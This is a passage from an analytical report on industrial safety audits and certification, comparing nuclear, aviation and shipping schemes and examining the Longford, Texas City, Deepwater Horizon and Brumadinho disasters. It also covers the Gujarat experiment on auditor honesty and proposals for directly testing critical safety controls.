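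The regulator, the NRC, also missed the corrosion, and had even let the plant postpone a shutdown meant for checking tubes for cracks. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to learn from relevant experience elsewhere. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary, mentions two earlier cases of acid corrosion on reactor lids, both in 1987. INPO had a system for circulating lessons between plants, but the plants still had to apply them.

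The near miss at Davis-Besse shows that expert review can miss a severe, long-standing fault. But one case cannot show how often INPO's evaluations fail, and there is no record of the faults they prevented.

### Comparison with ISO certification

All three schemes differ from ISO certification in several respects at once.

| | ISO certification | IOSA | ISM Code | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The company's own system, against a general standard | Airline operations, against a detailed common standard | The company's own system, ashore and aboard | Operations, maintenance, engineering and simulator exercises |
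| Auditors | Certifiers, who may not know the main hazard | Aviation auditors | Flag states or classification societies | Nuclear staff, including peers from other utilities |
| Consequences of failure | Correct the fault or lose the certificate | Loss of registration, which IATA membership requires | Ship cannot trade legally, and ports may detain it | Pressure from peers, higher premiums and, at worst, shutdown |
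| Near misses | Company reviews its own | Airline runs its own reporting system | Company must collect reports, but crews fear blame | INPO circulates lessons without naming the plant |
| What outsiders see | Certificate | Entry on the register | Certificates and port inspection results | Nothing |

The airline figures are the best evidence for any of these schemes, but they don't show which feature matters. Registered airlines might have fewer accidents because the standard is specific to aviation, because the auditors know the industry, or because the airlines were better to begin with. The ISM Code is also specific to its industry, but its results are much less convincing, so an industry-specific standard is probably not enough.

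Some classification societies audit more strictly than others. If ships certified by strict societies had fewer casualties than similar ships certified by lenient ones, that would be some evidence that the audits themselves help prevent casualties. IMO's panel could not make this comparison because most of the certifiers' data lacked the ship identification numbers needed to link each audit to later inspections and accidents.

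INPO has the most expert evaluators and the most serious consequences for failure, so its scheme is the one that most plausibly prevents disasters, but outsiders have the least evidence about it. The nuclear insurer is best placed to supply that evidence, because it sees the grades and pays for property damage, decontamination and interruptions to power. It charges plants with better grades lower premiums, which implies that it expects them to cost it less. However, it is a mutual company owned by the utilities, so it may also use the discount to encourage them to follow INPO's advice.

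## What inquiries found at certified and audited sites

Outsiders rarely see audit reports, but after a disaster a public inquiry can demand them and compare what the auditors wrote with what failed. The public records of four disasters, at a gas plant, a refinery, a drilling rig and a mine, are detailed enough to establish what certificate or audit each site had, what it covered and who already knew of the danger.

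### Longford

Esso Australia, a subsidiary of the American oil company Exxon, ran three adjoining gas plants at Longford in Victoria. It managed them under Exxon's Operations Integrity Management System (OIMS), whose 11 elements included risk assessment, training, management of change and incident investigation. There appears to be no public record of an outside certificate for Longford in 1998. OIMS has since gained certificates to ISO 14001 and ISO 45001, but the scope on LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* is "oversight" of OIMS across the whole company, so someone living near one of the plants would learn little from it.

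In March and April 1998, six months before the Longford explosion, a team from outside Esso Australia audited the company's use of OIMS and reported that it had applied the system successfully. Hopkins (2003), in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, writes that the audit gave Esso's board no bad news.

The Victorian coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, describe the accident at gas plant 1, the oldest of the three. The plant used chilled oil to absorb heavier hydrocarbons from the gas, then heated the oil to recover them. Hot oil circulating through heat exchangers supplied the heat. On the morning of 25 September 1998, the hot-oil pumps stopped, and for hours the operators could not get them running properly. Cold liquid kept flowing, and one exchanger, which normally ran at about 100°C, cooled to about −48°C, which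 made its steel brittle. Soon after noon the operators restarted a pump. Hot oil entered the exchanger, the steel cracked, and a cloud of gas drifted about 170 metres to an open flame. The explosion killed two men, injured eight and interrupted Victoria's gas supply for about two weeks.

The plant had no automatic protection against low temperatures. Exxon's investigators thought that such protection might have prevented the accident but that industry practice had not required it in the 1960s, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon: study might have identified Longford hazard*. The plant therefore depended on operators knowing what to do if the hot oil stopped. Their current manual had no instructions for that event. The "Red Book", a manual the plant no longer used, had an instruction to shut down part of the plant but did not explain the danger.

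A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) would almost certainly have revealed the hazard. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a process section by section and asks what would happen if there were, for example, no flow, a high level or a low temperature. Esso had carried out HAZOPs at the other two gas plants. It budgeted for one at gas plant 1 every year from 1995 to 1998, but never did it.

The delay also created a gap in another check. A 1994 risk assessment of the plant left out process upsets because the assessors expected the HAZOP to cover them the following year. The next assessment was due in 1997, but in 1996 Esso replaced its three-year interval for the highest-risk sites with a five-year interval for every site. Exxon's investigators pointed out that Esso had assessed 390 risk scenarios across its operations in the area. The 1994 scenarios for gas plant 1 did not include a loss of oil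 flow.

Hopkins criticises the auditors for missing that the HAZOP had not been done and that staff did not use the incident reporting system for process upsets, even when a whole system shut down. On 28 August 1998, four weeks before the explosion, the plant lost its flow of hot oil and ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch, but nobody reported it. Esso measured safety by lost-time injuries, so its staff reported events that had caused or might have caused such an injury. Esso set repair priorities the same way. A valve that mattered to the safety of the whole plant stayed broken for two weeks because its failure was unlikely to make anyone slip or fall. An error in operating the valve's manual bypass began the sequence that led to the explosion.

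At least two men on the site understood the danger, but neither had learned of it through OIMS. The judge who later sentenced Esso for breaches of safety law said that only one man had known, a Navy-trained fitter who saw the ice and left just before the explosion. The coroner's chronology includes another, a production coordinator who realised minutes before the explosion that the cold could make the metal fracture.

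The Royal Commission that investigated the disaster judged the audit's method flawed and described OIMS as repetitive, circular and impenetrable, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*. But Exxon's investigators considered Esso's procedures and training effective overall. The Commission's view fits the events better. The men dealing with the leak that morning had more than 200 years' combined experience at Longford, yet they tried to fix the problem by restarting the hot oil.

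### Texas City

At BP's refinery in Texas City, unlike at Longford, auditors repeatedly reported serious problems before the disaster. The published summaries of the two main inquiries do not mention a management-system certificate for the refinery, so the case is evidence only about audits.

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that raised the octane of petrol. They left a drain valve closed for more than three hours while liquid flowed into a tower. The liquid level, normally six and a half feet, rose to 158 feet (48 metres), while the level transmitter showed less than nine feet and falling. A high-level alarm also failed. Liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching excess liquid and vapour, which vented into the air. In under two minutes, about 7,600 gallons of flammable liquid shot out of the top of the drum, and an idling pickup truck set the vapour alight.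 The explosions killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers, and injured 180.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) traced the false reading to a calibration based on data sheets probably unchanged since 1975. It also found that a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. Cost had discouraged the refinery from installing one. The Board listed warnings from every year between 2002 and 2005.

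| Year | Where the warning came from | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | New refinery manager | Infrastructure and equipment in "complete decline" |
| 2002 | Follow-up study by BP | Possible major accident because of poor mechanical integrity |
| 2003 | External safety audit | Inadequate training, many overdue actions, poor condition of the plant |
| 2004 | Internal audit | No design calculations for many relief valves, a problem nearly ten years old |
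| 2004 | Safety culture survey | Exceptional fear of catastrophic incidents |
| 2005 | Refinery's safety business plan | A "key risk" that the site would kill someone within 12 to 18 months |

BP's executives in London received the audits and studies, and at least one member of the executive board saw them. The CSB called the company's response "too little and too late". Maintenance spending rose in 2004, but mostly to meet environmental requirements and respond to past accidents and breakdowns. The same year, executives challenged the refineries to cut their budgets by another 25 per cent.

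The warnings had so little effect partly because BP's injury rates were improving. On the CSB's recommendation, BP set up and paid for the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, James Baker. The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries and concluded that BP's trust in its improving injury rates had given it false confidence about process safety. BP had reduced injuries by working hard on slips, falls and vehicle accidents, but the CSB found that process safety had continued to deteriorate.

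Some of the refinery's safety records were also wrong. Supervisors knew that the level transmitter was faulty, but signed off equipment checks that no one had done. The maintenance software let staff close a work order without making the repair. An auditor who sampled completed checks and closed work orders could have found them in order even though the equipment was broken. The refinery had also investigated only three of eight earlier releases from the same blowdown drum. It had planned a review of the drum in 1994 but never completed it.

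Federal law already required BP to control these hazards. A study of the tower's pressure relief system was 13 years overdue, and a CSB investigator said thorough compliance with the process safety rule would probably have prevented the accident. Another written requirement would have added little without enforcement.

### Deepwater Horizon

Of the four sites, the Deepwater Horizon had the clearest set of certificates. It was a floating drilling rig that Transocean owned and operated, with the Marshall Islands as its flag state. BP had hired it to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked for 87 days.

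The ISM Code for ships also covered the rig because it could propel itself. The Marshall Islands delegated the certification to Det Norske Veritas (now DNV), which issued Transocean's document of compliance and the rig's safety management certificate. Another classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), issued the other statutory certificates. All of these documents were valid on the day of the explosion, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011).

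These certificates covered the vessel and how Transocean managed it, including the maintenance of safety equipment, but not BP's plan for the well. The Coast Guard regarded overdue work on the blowout preventer as a breach of the ISM Code. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well in an emergency, was the rig's most important critical control, and it did not stop the flow.

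Auditors twice found problems with the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer before the disaster in April 2010. In September 2009, inspectors working for BP reported that several of its original parts were well past the recommended date for recertification, and advised Transocean to overhaul them by the end of the year. The Coast Guard found no evidence that Transocean did so. Between 1 and 14 April 2010, inspectors hired by Transocean noted that the manufacturer had last certified some components in December 2000, although it should have been done at least every five years. Transocean said that it maintained the equipment according to its condition rather than on a fixed schedule, but it had not properly documented that programme. The Coast Guard investigated the vessel, not why the preventer failed to seal the well, so the overdue work is evidence of poor maintenance but not a proven cause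 of the disaster.

The 2009 inspection also found 390 overdue maintenance jobs, many of them high priority, totalling 3,545 hours of work. Transocean had marked some earlier findings as resolved even though the faults had returned or had never been properly repaired. Nobody on the rig could say which alarms were switched off, or why. The crew routinely silenced some gas alarms so that false alarms would not wake people. When gas reached the rig on 20 April, several alarms sounded on the bridge, but nobody shut down the engines, which may have ignited the second explosion.

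DNV did not have most of this information. Its own audit of the rig in 2009 had found that Transocean had never clearly documented the captain's overriding authority, as the ISM Code requires. But BP and Transocean had commissioned the inspections that covered the blowout preventer, and ABS had not told DNV about two serious incidents in 2008. In one, someone opened a valve during pipe repairs and flooded part of the hull, causing $920,000 of damage. In the other, the rig lost power for two minutes and with it the ability to hold its position over the well. An ABS surveyor may have wrongly believed that the ISM Code did not apply to the rig. The Coast Guard concluded that many of the rig's faults would each have counted as a nonconformity and could together have amounted to a major one, but that no single organisation knew about them all.

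The Coast Guard also relied on the certificates. When its officers examined a foreign vessel, they accepted valid ISM certificates as evidence of compliance and looked further only if they had clear grounds. They examined the Deepwater Horizon in the same limited way. The Marshall Islands had inspected the rig only through the classification societies. The Coast Guard believes it would probably have detained an American-registered rig in the same condition, though it made that judgement after the disaster.

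On 21 April, while the rig was burning, DNV endorsed Transocean's company-wide document of compliance in Houston. DNV later explained that an ISM audit examines a management system and does not investigate accidents, and that it had no objective evidence at the time that failures in the system had caused this one. That is a reasonable defence of a decision made within a day of the explosion. Refusing the endorsement would also have effectively stopped Transocean's ships worldwide, which any certifier would hesitate to do on early evidence. DNV's earlier decisions are harder to defend, because in 2009 it had found that another Transocean rig had not corrected faults from a previous audit, and in 2008 it had struggled to establish which of the company's vessels had valid certificates and up-to-date audits.

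The Coast Guard also pointed to a possible conflict of interest, because vessel owners pay the classification societies and decide what work they do, an arrangement researchers have since tested in experiments on auditors' pay. But BP and Transocean also paid for the inspections that found the worst faults. Those inspectors reported privately to clients who wanted to know the rig's condition, whereas DNV decided whether a client could keep operating.

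In March 2010, Lloyd's Register, another classification society, surveyed staff in Transocean's offices and on its vessels, and 43.6 per cent reported working in fear of reprisal if an incident or near miss occurred. The manager responsible for the ISM Code in Transocean's North American division could not explain to investigators how the company complied with it. The captain of the Deepwater Horizon remembered a slide presentation about the safety management system, but not its content, and could not recall where on the rig the system was kept.

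### Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine owned by Vale in Brumadinho, Brazil. The mud killed 270 people, many of them Vale workers in buildings below the dam. In June and September 2018, engineers from the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection and certification group, had signed declarations that the dam was stable, a much narrower kind of assurance than management-system certification.

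The declaration should have been more reliable than a management-system certificate because it concerned a single dam and the hazard that mattered most, and specialists in that hazard signed it after calculating the dam's strength. Neither a vague scope nor a lack of technical knowledge can explain what went wrong.

The critical control was the dam itself. A panel of engineers appointed by Vale's lawyers concluded in December 2019 that the waste had liquefied, suddenly losing its strength and flowing. The dam was steep, poorly drained and full of water. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated that its factor of safety for this kind of failure, the ratio of the material's strength to the load on it, was 1.09. They declared the dam stable even though specialists advising Vale had recommended a factor of at least 1.3.

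Emails obtained by investigators show that one of these engineers had doubted whether the dam would pass and expected Vale to press the firm to sign. In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide, and the case later moved to Brazil's federal courts. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse. People in both companies knew the factor of safety was low, but the workers in the canteen could not have learned this from the declaration alone.

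### Four kinds of failure

The disasters involved different failures of assurance, and each would have needed a different remedy.

| Kind of failure | Clearest example | What might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard outside the scope | BP's plan for the Macondo well, which the rig's ISM certificates did not cover | A comparison of the certificate's scope with the site's worst hazards |
| Hazard in scope but missed | Loss of hot oil at Longford | An auditor who asked to see the HAZOP for each plant |
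| Hazard found but not acted on | Decaying equipment at Texas City | A published list of overdue work on critical controls |
| False assurance | The stability declaration at Brumadinho | The calculation behind the declaration |

False assurance here means vouching for safety despite having evidence against it. This describes the Texas City supervisors who signed off checks on a transmitter they knew to be faulty, but not the Longford auditors, who seem to have believed their favourable report. One disaster can involve several kinds of failure. Deepwater Horizon involved at least two, because the well plan was outside the certificates' scope and the blowout preventer was inside it.

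Better training for auditors would help most with hazards that they miss. It would have made little difference at Texas City, where auditors had described the refinery's condition accurately for three years, or to the blowout preventer, whose overdue parts two teams of inspectors had reported. The people who received these findings did not act on them, and the certificate (where there was one) stayed valid. An outsider who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether auditors found nothing wrong or the site left serious findings unresolved.

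Certifiers could close part of that gap by suspending certificates when work on critical controls is overdue, but they would first have to know that it is overdue. On the Deepwater Horizon, the relevant findings were in reports that the certifier had not commissioned.

These cases show that a valid certificate or a favourable audit does not guarantee working critical controls, and few certifiers would claim that it does. Disaster inquiries cannot show whether certified sites have fewer disasters than others, which is the more useful question.

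### The sites that nobody investigated

A comparison of accident rates requires four numbers.

| | Major accident | No major accident |
|---|---|---|
| Certified sites | a | b |
| Uncertified sites | c | d |

The risk at certified sites is the share of them that have accidents, and the risk at uncertified sites is calculated the same way. Inquiries provide only examples of certified sites that had accidents. Certified sites that ran safely don't get public inquiries, so their number is missing, and it is usually far larger than the number that had accidents.

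Accident cases alone can make certification look useless even when certified sites are safer, because they don't show how many sites are certified. Suppose that 8,000 of an industry's 10,000 sites are certified, and that over several years 16 certified sites and eight uncertified ones have major accidents. Certified sites then have half the risk of uncertified ones (0.2 per cent against 0.4 per cent), even though two-thirds of the accidents happen at certified sites.

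Warning signs present the same difficulty, as they did in the shipping accidents that IMO's panel reviewed. Suppose inquiries found overdue maintenance at all 24 of the sites that had accidents. Their reports would be the same however common overdue maintenance was at accident-free sites, but its value as a warning sign would differ. If 90 per cent of the accident-free sites also had overdue maintenance, finding it at a site would raise that site's estimated risk only from 0.24 to 0.27 per cent. If only 10 per cent had it, finding it would raise the estimate to about 2.3 per cent, nearly ten times the average.

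The Baker Panel allows a better comparison than most inquiries because it examined Texas City and four other BP refineries that had not had a disaster on that scale. It found tolerance of serious departures from safe practice, and apparent complacency about serious process safety risks, at all five. Predicting such a disaster from these weaknesses would have been right for one refinery and, at least by then, wrong for four. The refineries did differ in degree. Workers at Cherry Point in Washington State trusted their managers and spoke openly, while the panel found no such trust at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. The severity of the weaknesses might therefore have been more informative than their presence alone, but five refineries are far too few to test this. The panel also did its work in 2006, after the explosion had changed how BP managed safety.

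Investigators search much harder than auditors do, which makes accident sites look more unusual than they are. The CSB interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for its Texas City report. An equally thorough search of a refinery that had never had an explosion would probably also find overdue studies, ignored warnings and alarming emails.

Inquiries also have to decide which causes to emphasise. Hopkins counts something as a cause if the accident would probably not have happened without it. By that test the number of causes is unlimited, and he shows that the parties at the Longford inquiry chose among them according to their interests and purposes. Esso blamed its operators. The insurers, who wanted to recover their losses, blamed Esso's negligence. The state government denied that its regulations had played any part, while the trade unions' council stressed their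 weaknesses because it hoped to change them. The Royal Commissioners had to consider whether Esso had broken the law, and they described the lack of training and procedures, for which Esso was legally liable, as the "real causes". Nobody emphasised Exxon's hands-off policy towards its subsidiaries, partly because Exxon was not a party to the proceedings.

The poor audit at Longford was a cause in Hopkins's sense, since a better one would probably have led Esso to carry out the HAZOP. This does not make poor audits a good predictor of explosions, because most plants that have them may never also have a broken valve, a stopped pump and an ill-timed restart. Hopkins notes that reasoning about what would have happened otherwise is speculative, and that removing any one of many causes would probably have prevented the accident.

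Researchers could learn more from accident cases by comparing them with a sample of accident-free sites, in what is called a case-control study. In the invented industry, 16 of the 24 accident sites were certified, odds of 2 to 1. A random sample of 240 accident-free sites would include about 192 certified and 48 uncertified ones, odds of 4 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 0.5, which recovers the halved risk without a survey of all 10,000 sites. But with only 24 accidents, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.2, so even data on every accident in the industry would not rule out that certification made no difference.

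The same design would work better for the warning signs, because some of them may distinguish accident sites from other sites much more clearly than a certificate does. Researchers would need to know how much work on critical controls was overdue at the accident-free sites on the same dates. Companies and their auditors have those records but seldom have to disclose them unless there is a disaster.

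## What auditors look for, and who pays them

By asking for the maintenance list, an auditor can usually find out how much work on a site's critical controls is overdue. Whether auditors ask for it and report what they find depends partly on what they think an audit is for and partly on who pays them.

### Corrective actions

When auditors find a fault, the company normally agrees to a corrective action, so these actions show what the auditors thought worth changing. Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 of them in *Audit masquerade* (2024), whose subtitle describes audits as providing "comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems". Hutchinson discussed the study on the podcast The Safety of Work, including the weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. Hutchinson described some audits as "very poorly calibrated" to exploring day-to-day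 work and operational risk.

This could happen at the imaginary silicones plant. An auditor notices that the procedure for confirming ingredients is two years past its review date. The company reissues it, gets every operator to sign it and closes the action within a week. At the next visit, the auditor sees a current procedure and a full set of signatures, but the night shift is still one person short and still mixes chemicals without the second check.

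Some paperwork findings concern serious hazards. Longford lacked a hazard study that would almost certainly have revealed the danger, and Texas City lacked the design calculations for many relief valves. A high share of paperwork among the corrective actions would therefore not prove that auditors ignore hazards. A list of actions also cannot show what the auditors overlooked, because a site with sound equipment and untidy files would produce the same list as a site where the auditors had not checked the equipment.

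Even audits that concentrate on physical safety can produce mostly paperwork findings. *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* describes a field test of checklists for barriers, the equipment and actions that stop a hazard from killing someone. A construction client used the checklists on 12 activities in two projects. Of the 144 items checked, 44 were unsatisfactory, and 40 of these involved inadequate documentation. This is partly because the checklists require documents wherever watching the work and talking to the crew cannot show whether a barrier is adequate.

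The client's results gave a "barrier index" of 69 per cent (100 divided by 144). If only the four other deviations had counted against the projects, the index would have been 97 per cent. Neither figure is obviously right, because a missing document may mean that a barrier is inadequate or just that nobody filed the form, and a manager could not tell which from the score alone.

In their work on safety audits, Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011) criticised scoring, paperwork done for its own sake, and auditors' lack of independence and competence. Scores cause particular trouble when managers' bonuses depend on them, because the discussion then turns to how many points to deduct for a finding. Scores from different audit methods may not be comparable. *A descriptive study of the OHS management auditing methods* compared 17 methods that organisations used to audit workplaces in Ontario's public sector.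 The methods varied widely in features that affect reliability, with some departures from international auditing standards.

### Faults that stay hidden

A competent and honest auditor can still miss a latent fault, which has no visible effect until a control has to work. For example, a stuck relief valve looks the same as a working one until the pressure rises.

Sampling is part of the reason. Suppose a plant has 400 relief valves, four of them stuck, and an auditor examines the test results for 20 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the four is about 81 per cent. Sampling is good for finding faults that are common across a site, such as a habit of skipping tests, but it is likely to miss the one bad valve on the most dangerous vessel. An auditor with expertise in process safety can do better by choosing the valves that matter most, but only if the test results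 are genuine.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre's bulletin *Key lessons from incidents related to audits* (2021) covers incidents in which auditors failed to address part of the operation or nobody followed up their findings. It advises companies to seek assurance rather than reassurance. A manager who wants assurance asks the auditor to try to show that a control doesn't work, while one who wants reassurance hopes to hear that everything is fine and is satisfied with a short list of minor findings.

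When an audit misses a problem, the company receives a favourable report, just as it would if the site were safe, and the mistake usually comes to light only if there is an accident. Investigators then often blame the quality of the audit. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examines what investigators mean by this and analyses their counterfactual reasoning, which compares the audit with what a better one would have done. Hindsight makes that comparison hard on the auditor. It would be fairer to have someone else repeat the auditor's measurements soon afterwards, at sites that have not had an accident.

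### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this for pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to have an outside firm audit them every year. The auditors visit three times a year, for about a day each time. They measure pollution in the plant's air emissions and waste water and send a report to the state regulator. The plant chooses the audit firm and pays it.

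The audit system had formal safeguards. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But prices suggested that many auditors were not doing proper audits. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (then about $800), while plants reported paying an average of about 24,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

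The researchers worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

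Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the usual arrangement. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, but only 41 per cent were within it according to the repeat readings. Even if every plant reported as over the limit really was over it, at most 44 per cent of those with a clean report were within it, so a clean report gave the regulator almost no information.

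The auditors also reported some of the cleanest plants as only just within the particulate limit. They put 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, whereas the repeat readings put 19 per cent there. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just below the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

The table combines five water pollutants and three air pollutants, using the estimates from the end of the second year.

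| Readings within the legal limit | Usual arrangement | Changed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Overstatement by auditors | 29 points | 5 points |

The changes removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some firms worked under both arrangements at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported more violations at plants where it worked under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the drop. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors reporting readings just below the particulate limit at 39 per cent of plants, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat readings.

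About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

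The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties, which were harshest for plants far above the limit. About 10 per cent of the plants had lost their water or electricity as a penalty at least once in the year before the study. Accurate audits changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could act on them, whereas at Texas City they went to managers who did too little.

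The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would have done little alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors known for leniency would still win business, and without repeat readings a plant could pay an auditor privately for a good report. There is some separate evidence on paying auditors for accuracy. When those payments began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new arrangement rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, but the researchers did not randomise the timing.

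### Auditors in other industries

Evidence from a much larger set of audits suggests the problem extends beyond Gujarat. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of the auditors had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male.

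The supply-chain results are associations, and nobody repeated the inspections. Buyers may pay for audits at the factories that worry them most, in which case those factories would have more violations whoever paid. The Gujarat experiment assigned plants at random, which rules out that explanation, so the two studies together make a reasonably strong case that the payer matters. The supply-chain results also suggest that a certifier could improve its audits without changing who pays, by training its auditors and sending a different one each time.

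Whether companies keep their commitments to find and correct violations also seems to depend on outside pressure. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act. Sites that had promised to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record. If the same is true of process safety, visiting certified companies less often, as OSHA did with members of Responsible Care, may make self-regulation less effective.

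### Measuring a barrier before it is needed

Gujarat's regulator had an advantage that process safety auditors often lack, because a plant emits pollution every working day and a second team can measure it again the following week. A barrier against a major accident may not be needed for decades. Until then nobody can observe whether it would work, so someone has to test it or infer its condition from inspections and calculations.

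For many barriers, testing is straightforward, and the arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Suppose that a gas detector fails without warning at a rate of λ per year, and that technicians test it every T years and repair any fault at once. The average share of time for which it is out of action is approximately:

λ × T / 2

The formula divides by 2 because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests. If the detector fails on average once in 20 years (λ = 0.05) and technicians test it every year, it is out of action about 2.5 per cent of the time. With a test every four years, the figure is nearly 10 per cent. If someone signs the test sheet every year without doing the test, the figure calculated from the records will still be 2.5 per cent, but after ten years there is a 39 per cent chance that the detector has failed.

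An inspector can distinguish these cases by repeating a few of the tests, but an auditor who only reads the test sheets cannot. If one in ten of a plant's recorded passes is false, repeating 20 of those tests at random gives an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false pass. By comparison, a study of serious accidents would need thousands of sites to detect a halving of the accident rate. Repeating a test is less exact than repeating a pollution reading, because the first test may free a sticking valve and the second would then find nothing wrong. It is still the nearest equivalent to what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

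Some barriers, such as dams, cannot be tested this way, because measuring their strength directly would mean loading them until they failed. At Brumadinho the evidence was a calculation, so the equivalent of a repeat reading would have been a second calculation by engineers whom Vale had neither chosen nor paid. This would have been useful, because the first engineers had signed despite their own result. But two competent engineers can differ more over the strength of wet mining waste than two laboratories are likely to differ over soot, so a second calculation would not always show who was right.

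Hazard identification is harder still to check, because there is no measurement to repeat. A second team can do its own study and compare lists of hazards, but both teams may miss the same one. Changing who pays auditors should make them more willing to report dangers they have recognised, but it will not help them spot hazards they don't understand.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. The false reports in Gujarat were extreme, and nothing comparable exists for ISO 14001 or ISO 45001 audits, in which the auditor judges a whole management system and seldom has a single number to falsify. But certifiers have the same basic conflict of interest, since the client chooses and pays them, and Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite certification and rotation rules, so formal safeguards may not be enough to control it. Relying on judgement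 could make the bias milder, because an auditor has no need to invent a figure, but also harder to detect, because an auditor can call a serious fault minor without writing anything plainly false.

### Verifying critical controls directly

An alternative to auditing the management system is to check the controls that are supposed to prevent accidents that could kill many people. For each type of accident, the company identifies the critical controls and writes a testable description of what each must do. It then tests the controls at set intervals, and an outside inspector repeats a sample of the tests without notice.

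At the imaginary silicones plant, a management-system auditor would ask for the hydrogen detector's calibration record and check that the plant had made someone responsible for it. An inspector verifying the control would release a little test gas beside the detector and time how long the alarm took to sound. The inspector would also visit the night shift to see whether a second person confirmed the ingredients. The inspector might then report that 46 of 50 critical controls worked and name the four that did not, which would be much more useful to a neighbour or an insurer than a certificate.

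The case for keeping the management-system audit is that controls decay unless someone maintains them. A detector that passes a test may fail a month later, and whether anyone notices depends on maintenance budgets, training and supervision, which a management system is meant to cover. Weaknesses in these areas can affect many barriers at once, so an auditor who finds one may prevent more trouble than an inspector who finds a single dead detector. This is a good reason to audit the management system as well as test the controls, but a weaker reason to rely on the audit alone, because repeated tests would also show whether the management system was keeping the controls in order.

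Direct verification has other limits. Like a management-system audit, it depends on the company having identified its hazards. Human actions are harder to verify than equipment because people follow procedures more carefully while someone is watching. When physical evidence of barriers is hard to get, inspectors can easily go back to checking documents, as the construction checklists show.

Someone also has to pay the inspectors. In 1998, Er, Kunreuther and Rosenthal proposed third-party inspections to prevent major accidents at chemical plants. If each plant hired its own inspectors, the scheme would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A regulator could instead assign the inspectors and pay them from a levy on all plants. An insurer could also employ them, since it, like the American nuclear insurer, would lose money if it overlooked a serious hazard. But an insurer cares mainly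 about the losses it covers, which may be much smaller than the harm to people living near the plant. An insurer competing for customers may also not want to be known for strict inspections.

### Third-party audits under the American rules

American law requires outside audits of process safety only in limited cases. Sites under the Risk Management Program must audit their own compliance at least every three years. EPA's 2024 rule requires a third party to do the next audit if a site has had a reportable accident, or if the authorities order it because of dangerous conditions. The agency had introduced a similar requirement in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. Sites have until May 2027 to comply with the 2024 requirement.

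The rule deals with part of the conflict of interest. It sets competence standards for auditors, restricts their other business with the site, and bars them from benefiting financially from the outcome beyond their fee. However, the site still chooses and pays the auditor, and the rule does not provide for routine repeat measurements. In those respects it is closer to Gujarat's usual arrangement than to the arrangement that worked there.

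It also covers few sites. By EPA's figures for 2023, accidents would have triggered third-party audits at no more than about 0.7 per cent of regulated facilities. Most sites with a badly maintained critical control have not yet had an accident that would bring in an outside auditor. Focusing on sites that have had accidents is still sensible if inspectors are scarce, because those sites are probably more dangerous on average.

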